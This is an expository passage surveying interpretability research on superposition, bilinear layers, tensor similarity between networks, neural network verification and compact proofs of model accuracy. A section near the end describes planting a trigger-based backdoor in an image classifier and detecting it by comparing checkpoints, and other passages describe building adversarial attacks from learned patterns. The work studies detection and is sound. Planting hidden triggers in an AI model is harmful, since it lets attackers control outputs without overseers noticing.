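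A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the construction on a network with hand-set weights. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of four neurons each, so 2,228 circuit neurons had to share 1,000 network neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector five times, but only if an on/off signal was on. At every layer, a pair of ReLUs arranged much like f above removed errors smaller than 0.25 from this signal. The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three rotations. After that, noise opened gates that only inactive circuits used, which let in more noise and opened more gates. This threshold problem made the errors grow faster than the theory predicted.

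In a reply to a comment on the post, its author said that the framework does work when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each and D the width of the network. For this network, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing any neurons. For a wider network with 10,000 neurons per layer, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

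These networks show that mechanisms can add up, but training might not produce anything like them. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from toy models. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them negligible, to protect neurons from irrelevant inputs, but its own toy model had dense circuits. Another trained toy network seemed to compute in superposition, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably does not. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a better candidate, trained with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. Its weights resemble the sparse codes that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proposed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The $L^4$ paper calls the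 match suggestive and leaves open whether the result extends to networks with several layers.

One preliminary measurement in language models comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction. They expected unrelated subcomponents to interact little. If a network looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and does arithmetic on months in the same layer, interference between the two could cause wrong answers, so training should discourage it.

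To check, they scored each pair of subcomponents that feed an MLP layer's neurons by multiplying how strongly both connect to the same neurons by how often both are important and strongly active at the same point in the text. They scaled the scores so that each subcomponent scores 1 with itself. If two subcomponents had identical connections and activated equally strongly, but the second was active at only 1% of the points where the first was, the first would score 0.01 with the second.

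Most scores in the first layer were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents of the same mechanism, or involved a small group of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more large scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues say may mean their method split that layer badly. They call the measure crude, partly because it doesn't record whether an interaction changes the model's output, and they say they can't yet tell whether these interactions will be simple enough to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also calls it an open question whether splitting the weights separates intended connections from interference.

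A low score also depends on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the overlap in connections from the subcomponents' weights, but they use text to measure how often two subcomponents are active together. Two mechanisms that share many neurons will score near zero if that text never activates both at once, even though they could disrupt each other on an input that activates both.

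## Does removing the nonlinearity allow a reading valid for all inputs?

Gates make a layer hard to read because the layer can apply a different matrix to each input. One response is to train networks without gates. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other nonlinearity, so its weights give a single formula that is exact for every input. Researchers have used this formula to read digit classifiers, simplify deeper networks, and compare networks without running them. As with a purely linear network, we still need data to tell which terms in the formula matter.

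### The formula for a bilinear layer

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer defined the layer as a gated linear unit without the activation function. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, A and B, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. If a and b are the rows of A and B that belong to one neuron, that neuron computes

(a·x)(b·x)

Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the product xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient aᵢbⱼ. The coefficients for all the neurons form a third-order tensor, which is a three-dimensional table indexed by neuron, first input and second input. This tensor is the same for every x.

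Another matrix then combines the neurons into outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of neurons, so we can add up their coefficients with the same weights and get one square matrix, Q, for that output. The output is then

xᵀQx = the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j

Biases fit into the same formula if we add an extra input that always equals 1.

Different weights can produce the same output. A neuron with a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1) computes 2x₁x₂, and its Q has a 2 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Swapping a and b moves the 2 to the bottom left corner but leaves the function alone, because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁. To remove this ambiguity, we average Q with its mirror image across the diagonal, a step called symmetrization. Both neurons then have the matrix

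Q = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. These are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the factor for each one is its eigenvalue, λ. If the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1, the output becomes

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term involves only one direction, so we can study the terms separately. For the matrix above, the eigenvalues are +1, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −1, for the direction (1, −1)/√2. The formula therefore splits the product into two squares:

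2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The two eigenvalues have the same size, so judged by the weights alone, the two directions matter equally. But suppose that x₁ = x₂ in all the data. Then the second square is always zero, so deleting it changes nothing on the data. Deleting the first makes every output zero. The mean squared change in the output from deleting any one term is λ² × E[(v·x)⁴]. As with a single weight, the first factor comes from the network and the second from the data. If a new input has x₁ and x₂ that differ, the full formula is still correct, but an explanation fitted to the data might not be.

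Eigenvectors can also mix separate mechanisms together because, like the singular vectors of SVD, they have to be at right angles to each other. Pearce and colleagues, who introduced this way of reading bilinear layers, expect the problem to be worst when Q has many large eigenvalues.

Choosing an output first keeps the problem to matrices, which have a standard decomposition, but whole tensors are harder to decompose. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest number of simple terms that add up to a given tensor is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. For some tensors, a best approximation with a fixed number of terms doesn't even exist.

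### Reading digits and sentiment

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small networks with one bilinear layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The last matrix in such a network produces a score for each digit, so the meanings of all ten outputs are known. They computed Q for each digit and projected its eigenvectors back onto the pixels to display them as images.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and many of the images made sense. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors picked out the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two picked out the bottom of the digit. The negative ones were less clear but tended to show strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The patterns were also similar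 across training runs, since the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks of the same size had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

Networks trained without added noise had top eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to build a mask that, when added to an image, makes the network misread the digit. They restricted the mask to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. A ranking based on the data would have given those pixels little importance. The researchers found the pattern in the weights, but they needed the data to count how rarely the pixels are active.

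Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. Stephen Casper had trained an MNIST classifier with a secret labelling rule and challenged others to find it. The label was "true" if an image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the original puzzle, but they used the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and computed Q for the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector computed the similarity used in the rule.

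This is good evidence that the eigenvectors can recover a real computation, though the test was favourable. The squared term (v·x)² is equally large whether x matches the pattern v or its negative, so a rule about a picture and its negative suits a bilinear layer unusually well. The group also had to train a new network, because their method doesn't work on Casper's original architecture.

Unlike the ten digits, the outputs of a language model's middle layer have no existing names. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on a model's activations to rewrite them as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on a six-layer bilinear transformer that writes children's stories, then used the transformer's weights to work out how its input features combine into output features.

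They describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It computes a feature that favours positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not", in contexts where the model would otherwise favour negative words. Features for negation interact strongly with features for negative sentiment, but features within each group don't interact much with one another. The matrix therefore looks like the small Q above, with x₁ as negation and x₂ as negative sentiment. If only one signal is present, the positive and negative squares are equal and cancel. If both are present, only the positive square remains. The two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the example. The activation computed from those two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

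In larger models too, a few eigenvectors were often enough. Most features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation built from two eigenvectors, measured only where the feature was active. But this result depended heavily on how the researchers had obtained the features. In one model they trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, even though the language model's weights stayed the same. As Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, the features to analyze came from data, whereas in the digit networks the weights also determined what to analyze.

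### Stacking bilinear layers

One bilinear layer produces terms with two factors, such as x₁x₂. A second layer multiplies pairs of those terms, producing terms with up to four factors, and L layers can produce terms with up to 2ᴸ. A stack of bilinear layers still computes a single polynomial that is exact for every input, but the polynomial quickly becomes too large to write out. With three layers and 256 inputs, the full tensor for one output would have 256⁸ entries, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

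*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that simplifies the whole tensor without ever writing it out. The algorithm starts at the input and rewrites each layer so that it preserves lengths, moving whatever remains into the next layer. This doesn't change what the network computes. The algorithm then works back from the output and finds directions at each connection between layers, ordered by how much they contribute to the whole network's tensor. It drops the ones that contribute least.

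They applied it to a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The network was about 85% accurate. Dropping around 70% of its dimensions did not affect accuracy, and dropping 90% reduced it only slightly. Ordinary SVD, applied to each layer separately, did not reveal that so few dimensions were needed. By one measure of how many dimensions a connection effectively uses, SVD gave between 83 and 229, while the new algorithm gave between 2 and 13.

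Much of the simplicity came from the first two layers, which were almost linear. About 90% of their strength was in terms that multiply a signal by the constant input of 1, so these layers mostly added signals together. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, and the strongest one for each digit looked like a typical example of that digit. They expect deeper networks to contain interactions across several layers that will be harder to interpret.

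The algorithm comes with a proof that dropping directions changes the tensor's entries by no more than a chosen amount, but the group left a bound on the loss for future work. A direction can contribute a lot to the tensor and very little to the outputs on images of house numbers, or the reverse. In this network, ranking directions by either contribution seems to give fairly similar results, but the evidence for this is the accuracy the group measured on test images. Dooms and colleagues list bringing the dataset into the decomposition as ongoing work.

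### Comparing two networks

In May 2026 some of the same researchers used this mathematics to test whether two networks compute the same thing (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*). For networks built from bilinear parts, their measure, tensor similarity, avoids the weaknesses of two common tests. Comparing the networks' outputs on a dataset misses any difference that the dataset doesn't trigger. Comparing the weights entry by entry, which the researchers call matrix cosine, counts differences that have no effect, such as a change in the order of the neurons.

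The method compares two networks without using any data. It combines each network's weights into its tensor, which makes the order and scaling of the neurons irrelevant, and then symmetrizes the tensor. For a single layer, two networks compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between these two tensors, treated as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 only when one list is a positive multiple of the other. This gives the paper's main theorem, that a score of 1 means one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every possible input.

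In practice, the theorem's guarantee is weaker for deeper networks, because the algorithm symmetrizes each layer separately to avoid writing out the full tensor. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute proportional functions, but networks that compute proportional functions can now score below 1. For example, one two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring each input and multiplying the squares, and another can multiply the inputs and square the product. The layer-by-layer calculation gives these networks a score of 0, even though they compute the same function. A low score for deep networks could therefore be due entirely to differences in how they arrange the same calculation.

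Scores below 1 also need some interpretation, and for this Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues bring in a Gaussian distribution. They weight the tensors' entries so that the product of two tensors equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when every input number is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For two single-layer networks with symmetric matrices Q and R and no biases, this average is

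2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by the size of each network's own outputs, calculated the same way, gives the score. We can compute all of this from the weights, without drawing any samples.

The earlier example shows how tensor similarity differs from a comparison on data. Suppose one network computes 2x₁x₂ and another computes only the first of its two squares, ½(x₁ + x₂)². If x₁ = x₂ in all the data, the two networks' outputs on that data are identical. Their tensor similarity is only 2/(2 × √3), or about 0.58, because the Gaussian includes many inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

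### The backdoor test

To test whether this sensitivity is useful, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear network. They trained the network on SVHN, then continued training on a mixture in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81%, so measuring that accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

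The researchers saved checkpoints (copies of the network) throughout training and compared every pair. They measured separation as the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A higher value means the comparison distinguishes more sharply between the network before and after the attack.

| What they compared | Separation |
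|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry (matrix cosine) | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did better than the two other methods that don't require knowing the trigger, and it did best on the output that the attack had changed. An investigator could compute the score for all ten digits, so they wouldn't need to know which digit's output that was. Running the network on images with the diamond gave the clearest result, but that requires already knowing the trigger.

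A related experiment suggests that the score doesn't change with just any further training. The group trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. During a control stage of continued training on all ten digits, the part of the tensor for digit 9 stayed similar. After the group removed 9, that part again resembled its counterpart in the networks that had not been trained on any 9s.

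The backdoor test compares checkpoints from before and after the attack, so someone who has only the finished network, without a clean version, can't use it. The test shows that something about digit 9 has changed, but it also doesn't reveal the black diamond, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments demonstrate detection better than they identify the components responsible. In this small case the weights held evidence that ordinary images did not reveal, but that doesn't settle whether rare triggers generally call for this kind of analysis.

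### What a score below 1 leaves open

The theorem about a score of 1 holds for all inputs, but it will rarely apply to two networks trained differently, because their score will nearly always be below 1. The meaning of a score below 1 depends on the Gaussian.

Suppose two networks differ by c(v·x)², where v is a direction of length 1. If x is drawn from a standard Gaussian, v·x follows a standard bell curve and its fourth power averages 3, so the root-mean-square size of the difference is c√3. At the input x = 10v, the difference is 100c, about 58 times as large. For images with 1,024 pixels, a typical Gaussian input has a length of about 32, so 10v is shorter than most. It is unusual only because all of its length lies along v, and a random sample would practically never include it.

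Suppose c is 0.01, and the first network's outputs have a root-mean-square size of 1 and are uncorrelated with the difference. The score is then about 0.99985. But at x = 10v the two networks differ by 1, which is as large as the first network's typical output. The difference at extreme inputs, relative to the average, also grows quickly with depth. Three bilinear layers can produce a difference of c(v·x)⁸, which at x = 10v is about 70,000 times its root-mean-square size. A score just below 1 therefore limits the average difference over one distribution, but the difference on particular inputs can still be large.

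For a single layer without biases, the worst-case difference in an output can be computed from the weights. If D is the difference between the two symmetric matrices for that output, then the largest difference among inputs of length r is r² times the largest absolute value of D's eigenvalues. The similarity score doesn't give this maximum because it combines all the eigenvalues into one number.

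A Gaussian is also a strange choice of inputs for most networks. Its samples look like static when displayed as images. In another of the paper's experiments, a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This task has only 12,769 possible inputs, each a list of two 1s and 224 0s, and a Gaussian practically never produces any of them. A Gaussian favours no direction, so it is a natural default when we know nothing about the inputs, but it still specifies how often each kind of input occurs, as any data distribution does.

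Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much this matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different distributions. They then compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on their own data. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the second largest, and the networks learned never to choose it. The correlation there was 0.61, because many of the weights had no influence on the result. Tensor similarity thus matched behaviour on the networks' own data well when that data used most of the weights. Large networks may have many weights that matter little on their data, so a test on networks with four inputs is only mildly reassuring about larger ones.

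In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter raised this problem for language models, suggesting that much of the measured difference between two models would come from how they respond to random strings. One of the researchers replied that they saw this as a benefit, and that anyone interested in a particular dataset could use the dataset's covariance in the formula instead of the Gaussian's.

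The reply makes sense for someone looking for backdoors, because a trigger could be a meaningless string. But there are far more random strings than triggers, and harmless differences on the others might hide the difference on the trigger. The experiments don't settle whether this happens. In a comparison of 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model, tensor similarity showed distinct stages of training that other measures blurred together, but that experiment had no planted change to find. Using a dataset's covariance would reduce the noise from random strings, but it would make the method depend on data again.

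Gauderis and Dooms, two of the researchers behind this line of work, treat some dependence on data as unavoidable. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), they and their colleagues write that the faithfulness of an explanation "is relative to a data distribution". Their framework lets the user choose the inputs on which an explanation has to be accurate, for example only naturally occurring inputs, or also inputs that researchers have altered to test causes.

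### Performance, and networks that are not bilinear

These methods will be of limited use if nobody wants to train bilinear networks, but so far these networks seem to perform only slightly worse than standard ones. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer language models and found that a model with SwiGLU, the gated unit common in current models, reached the same loss as a bilinear one with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the two models' losses were nearly equal (1.337 and 1.336). The networks that Dooms and colleagues trained on house numbers were between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than networks with ReLUs.

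A fully bilinear transformer also has to replace the softmax in its attention heads. One way is to compute two sets of attention scores and multiply them together. Logan Riggs trained models with about 500 million parameters this way for *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), and found that they needed about 4% more data than standard models to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The range is wide partly because the new attention had more parameters and because smaller models did much worse, perhaps as a result of starting from settings tuned for standard attention. Riggs also kept a normalization step inside the attention heads that doesn't fit the tensor formula, so the exact analysis doesn't cover a small part of these models. Nobody in this line of work has tested bilinear models at the size of leading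 commercial ones.

Tensor similarity doesn't apply to standard architectures, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call its primary limitation. One way around this is to convert an existing model. SwiGLU has a setting that controls how sharply its gate bends, and at zero the gate becomes linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually reduced this setting to zero while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a comparison run that kept the gates nonlinear. The converted model's MLP layers could then be read exactly, but the converted model might not share every mechanism with the original.

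The other way is to approximate the unmodified network. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the linear or quadratic function that best fits a standard MLP layer or gated unit. One can then compute eigenvectors for the quadratic version as for a bilinear layer. The formulas use the network's weights and an assumed distribution of inputs, which must be a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

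A single ReLU shows why the input distribution matters. When the input is Gaussian, the slope of the best linear fit equals the probability that the input is positive. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.5. With the same standard deviation, the slope rises to about 0.98 if the mean is 2 and falls to about 0.02 if the mean is −2. The weight is the same in all three cases, so a reading of the linear approximation depends partly on the assumed input distribution.

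For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, Belrose and Rigg chose a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten classes of digits. On inputs from that mixture, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They also used the linear approximation to attack the original network. Removing the approximation's four strongest directions from the test images brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

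## What can be proved about every input?

An approximation like Belrose and Rigg's can closely match a network on average without showing how far the two differ on a particular input. Showing that no input makes a network behave in a certain way requires a proof. Researchers can construct such proofs from the weights, but as networks grow, the proofs tend to become either very long or very weak.

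### Guarantees and explanations

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set. For the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), one such guarantee is that f(x) never exceeds 2 when x is between 0 and 2. An average-case guarantee covers a distribution of inputs. If x is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the average of f(x) is 0.75. An explanation gives the reason for the behaviour. Here, the second ReLU cancels any further increase in the first once x passes 1.

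A worst-case guarantee is needed when an attacker can choose the input or when a single failure would be a disaster. An average-case guarantee is enough to predict how often a network will make mistakes in ordinary use, and testing can provide one without examining the weights. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 random inputs from a distribution, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below 0.1%. We still don't know which inputs, if any, cause errors. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) pursues statistical guarantees for language models, using features from sparse autoencoders to build a simpler stand-in for the model.

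An explanation can help people predict the effect of a change, such as deleting a weight, but it comes with no limit on how wrong it might be. A computer can prove a guarantee without anyone learning how the network works.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get a worst-case guarantee. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, one step at a time from the input to the output.

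When x runs from 0 to 2, the first ReLU in f outputs something between 0 and 2. The second ReLU receives x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, so it outputs something between 0 and 1. f subtracts the second output from the first, so these ranges bound the result between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which is wider than the true range of [0, 1].

The bound is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not track the fact that both gates receive the same x. Reaching −1 would require x to be 0 at the first gate and 2 at the second, which is impossible.

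Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. For x from 0 to 1, the second gate stays closed and the bound is exactly [0, 1]. Above 1, a piece of width w gives [1 − w, 1 + w], so pieces 0.1 wide bring the overall upper bound down to 1.1. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

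The looseness can also compound with depth. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals x whenever x is at least 0, so a chain of layers that each compute this function passes any x between 0 and 1 through unchanged. For inputs in that range, interval arithmetic gives bounds of [−1, 2] after one layer, [−2, 4] after two, and [−512, 1024] after ten. The looseness doesn't compound if we feed the output of f into another copy of f, because the ReLUs clip the bound back to [−1, 2].

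Stronger methods bound each activation between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants, so matching terms can cancel. For instance, when both gates in f are open, x − (x − 1) is exactly 1. If the bounds are still too loose, the method picks a gate and handles the open and closed cases separately.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting on every gate gives the exact answer. Within one gate pattern a ReLU network is linear, so linear programming can find its largest output efficiently. However, m undecided gates can produce up to 2^m patterns. Probably no efficient method works in every case, because deciding whether some input in a region makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete.

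NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This problem is in NP because, given the right gate pattern, linear programming can quickly confirm that a suitable input exists. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

Verification is this hard because we can turn 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, we are given a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c" and must decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause hold. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If the network has one such ReLU per clause, their sum is the number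 of failed clauses.

We also have to exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends, so we give the network a second output that sums this expression over all the inputs. Some choice of inputs between 0 and 1 makes both outputs zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such a choice exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

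VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, uses a similar encoding to check the tools for bugs, since the right answers are known in advance. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082.

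The number of parameters doesn't by itself show how much these proofs cover, because the size of the input region matters as much. The largest network was VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs, and some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The two vision transformers had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about a fortieth as many as the tiny language model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied. For these, the task was to prove that changing each colour value in a given image by at most 1/255 would never change the classification. To make even this problem easier, the team that proposed the benchmark had cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the usual normalization step.

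One benchmark required a safety property to hold for every state a control system could be in. Its networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another benchmark covered a whole square of inputs with networks of up to 67 million parameters, but these networks had only two inputs and a special structure that allows fast verification.

Even a proof for every input in a region depends on how a computer does arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

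Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied verification to explanations of attention in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Researchers often observe on a single input that a head attends mostly to certain tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove whether the same few tokens keep the most attention when the input changes by up to a chosen amount, and they also bound how spread out the attention can become. Their method preserves the constraint that a head's attention shares add up to one, which would be lost if each share had its own separate interval. These certificates cover a neighbourhood of one input, so someone still has to choose that input.

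### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use little information about what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could shorten a proof about its overall accuracy. They chose a task called Max-of-K, in which the network must output the largest of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their main case, K = 4, has 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million.

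They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the sequences. Each model had one layer with one attention head, a residual stream of 32 numbers and no MLP. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number four larger than another gets about 140 times as much. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

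Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that, for any weights in this architecture, a certain calculation gives a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. The second is that calculation, carried out on a trained model's weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

The longest proof runs the model on every sequence. A much shorter one uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Mixing several wrong numbers can't do more harm than repeating the worst of them, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last (which also affects the attention scores) and one other. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof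 can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The worst case for all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The models get most of the sequences in that gap right, but the proof fails to establish this. The second method's advantage grows with K. For K = 20, checking every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the second method guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

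The third proof loses accuracy for much the same reason as interval arithmetic did on f. When two terms depend on the same number, bounding each term separately allows that number to take different values in each. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9%.

They also use the proofs to measure understanding. If an explanation captures how a model works, it should allow a short proof with a tight bound. The 151 models provide some evidence for this. The explanation treats the attention scores as varying along a single direction, and proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for the models where this was closer to true. The copying step was the part of the calculation that they could not shorten much, and they also did not fully understand it.

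### Where the input distribution enters

The calculation uses only the weights, but the accuracy it bounds is an average over a distribution in which every sequence is equally likely. The choice of distribution affects how much each error counts. In a typical model, the copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. Sequences containing only these numbers make up only about 0.01% of all sequences, so errors on them barely lower the average. Someone who used the model only on numbers from 0 to 6 might find it much less accurate.

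Gross and colleagues point out that their method can handle other distributions. It first proves that the model is right on certain groups of sequences, then adds up how often those groups occur. Only the second step depends on the distribution, so a new distribution requires repeating only that step with new frequencies. If the model received only sequences outside those groups, the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 0%.

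### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the attention scores, which left the product of four matrices that looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, this remainder changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. Consecutive numbers have scores about 7 apart on the same scale, so the remainder has little effect.

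Multiplying the four matrices together would show how small the remainder is, but a short proof has to avoid some of that multiplication. It must instead allow for the worst case, in which each matrix produces the inputs that the next one amplifies most. Bounding the remainder with the largest singular value of each matrix gives about 43. A calculation that takes less compute, based on the sum of each matrix's squared entries, gives 2,732. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 440, so the second bound is too loose to prove even that the head gives 63 a higher score than 0.

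A more careful method brought the bound down to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but a version fast enough for much larger models gave 97. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" because they know of no pattern that explains why the errors stay small when the matrices are combined. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If so, the problem is likely to get worse in deep networks, where errors from one layer pass through all the later ones.

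They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions about the noise with arguments about what typically happens. Research on estimating the probability of rare outputs makes a similar trade. The result would be an estimate that could be wrong, so it would not be a proof about every input.

### Proofs for other networks

Max-of-K models have no MLP layers, which hold much of the nonlinearity in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a transformer with a ReLU MLP. The model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, but had not explained how the MLP combines these waves.

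Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and for a frequency k and a possible answer c, the exact area under the curve is

⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct answer. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each narrow rectangle, and the widths of the rectangles limit the total error. The group could therefore bound the MLP's output for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without running the model on each pair. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The method worked because the errors had a known structure, unlike the noise in the Max-of-K models.

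Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Two teams had proposed explanations of networks trained on group operations, which combine two elements of a set into a third, as when one rotation follows another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that both explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new explanation and turns it into proofs that give informative accuracy bounds for most of the trained models. In one example, its proof guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%. This favours the new explanation but doesn't refute the rival one, since someone might still find a better proof based on it.

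In all of these cases, people had to devise the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The paper bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10, before counting the new errors.

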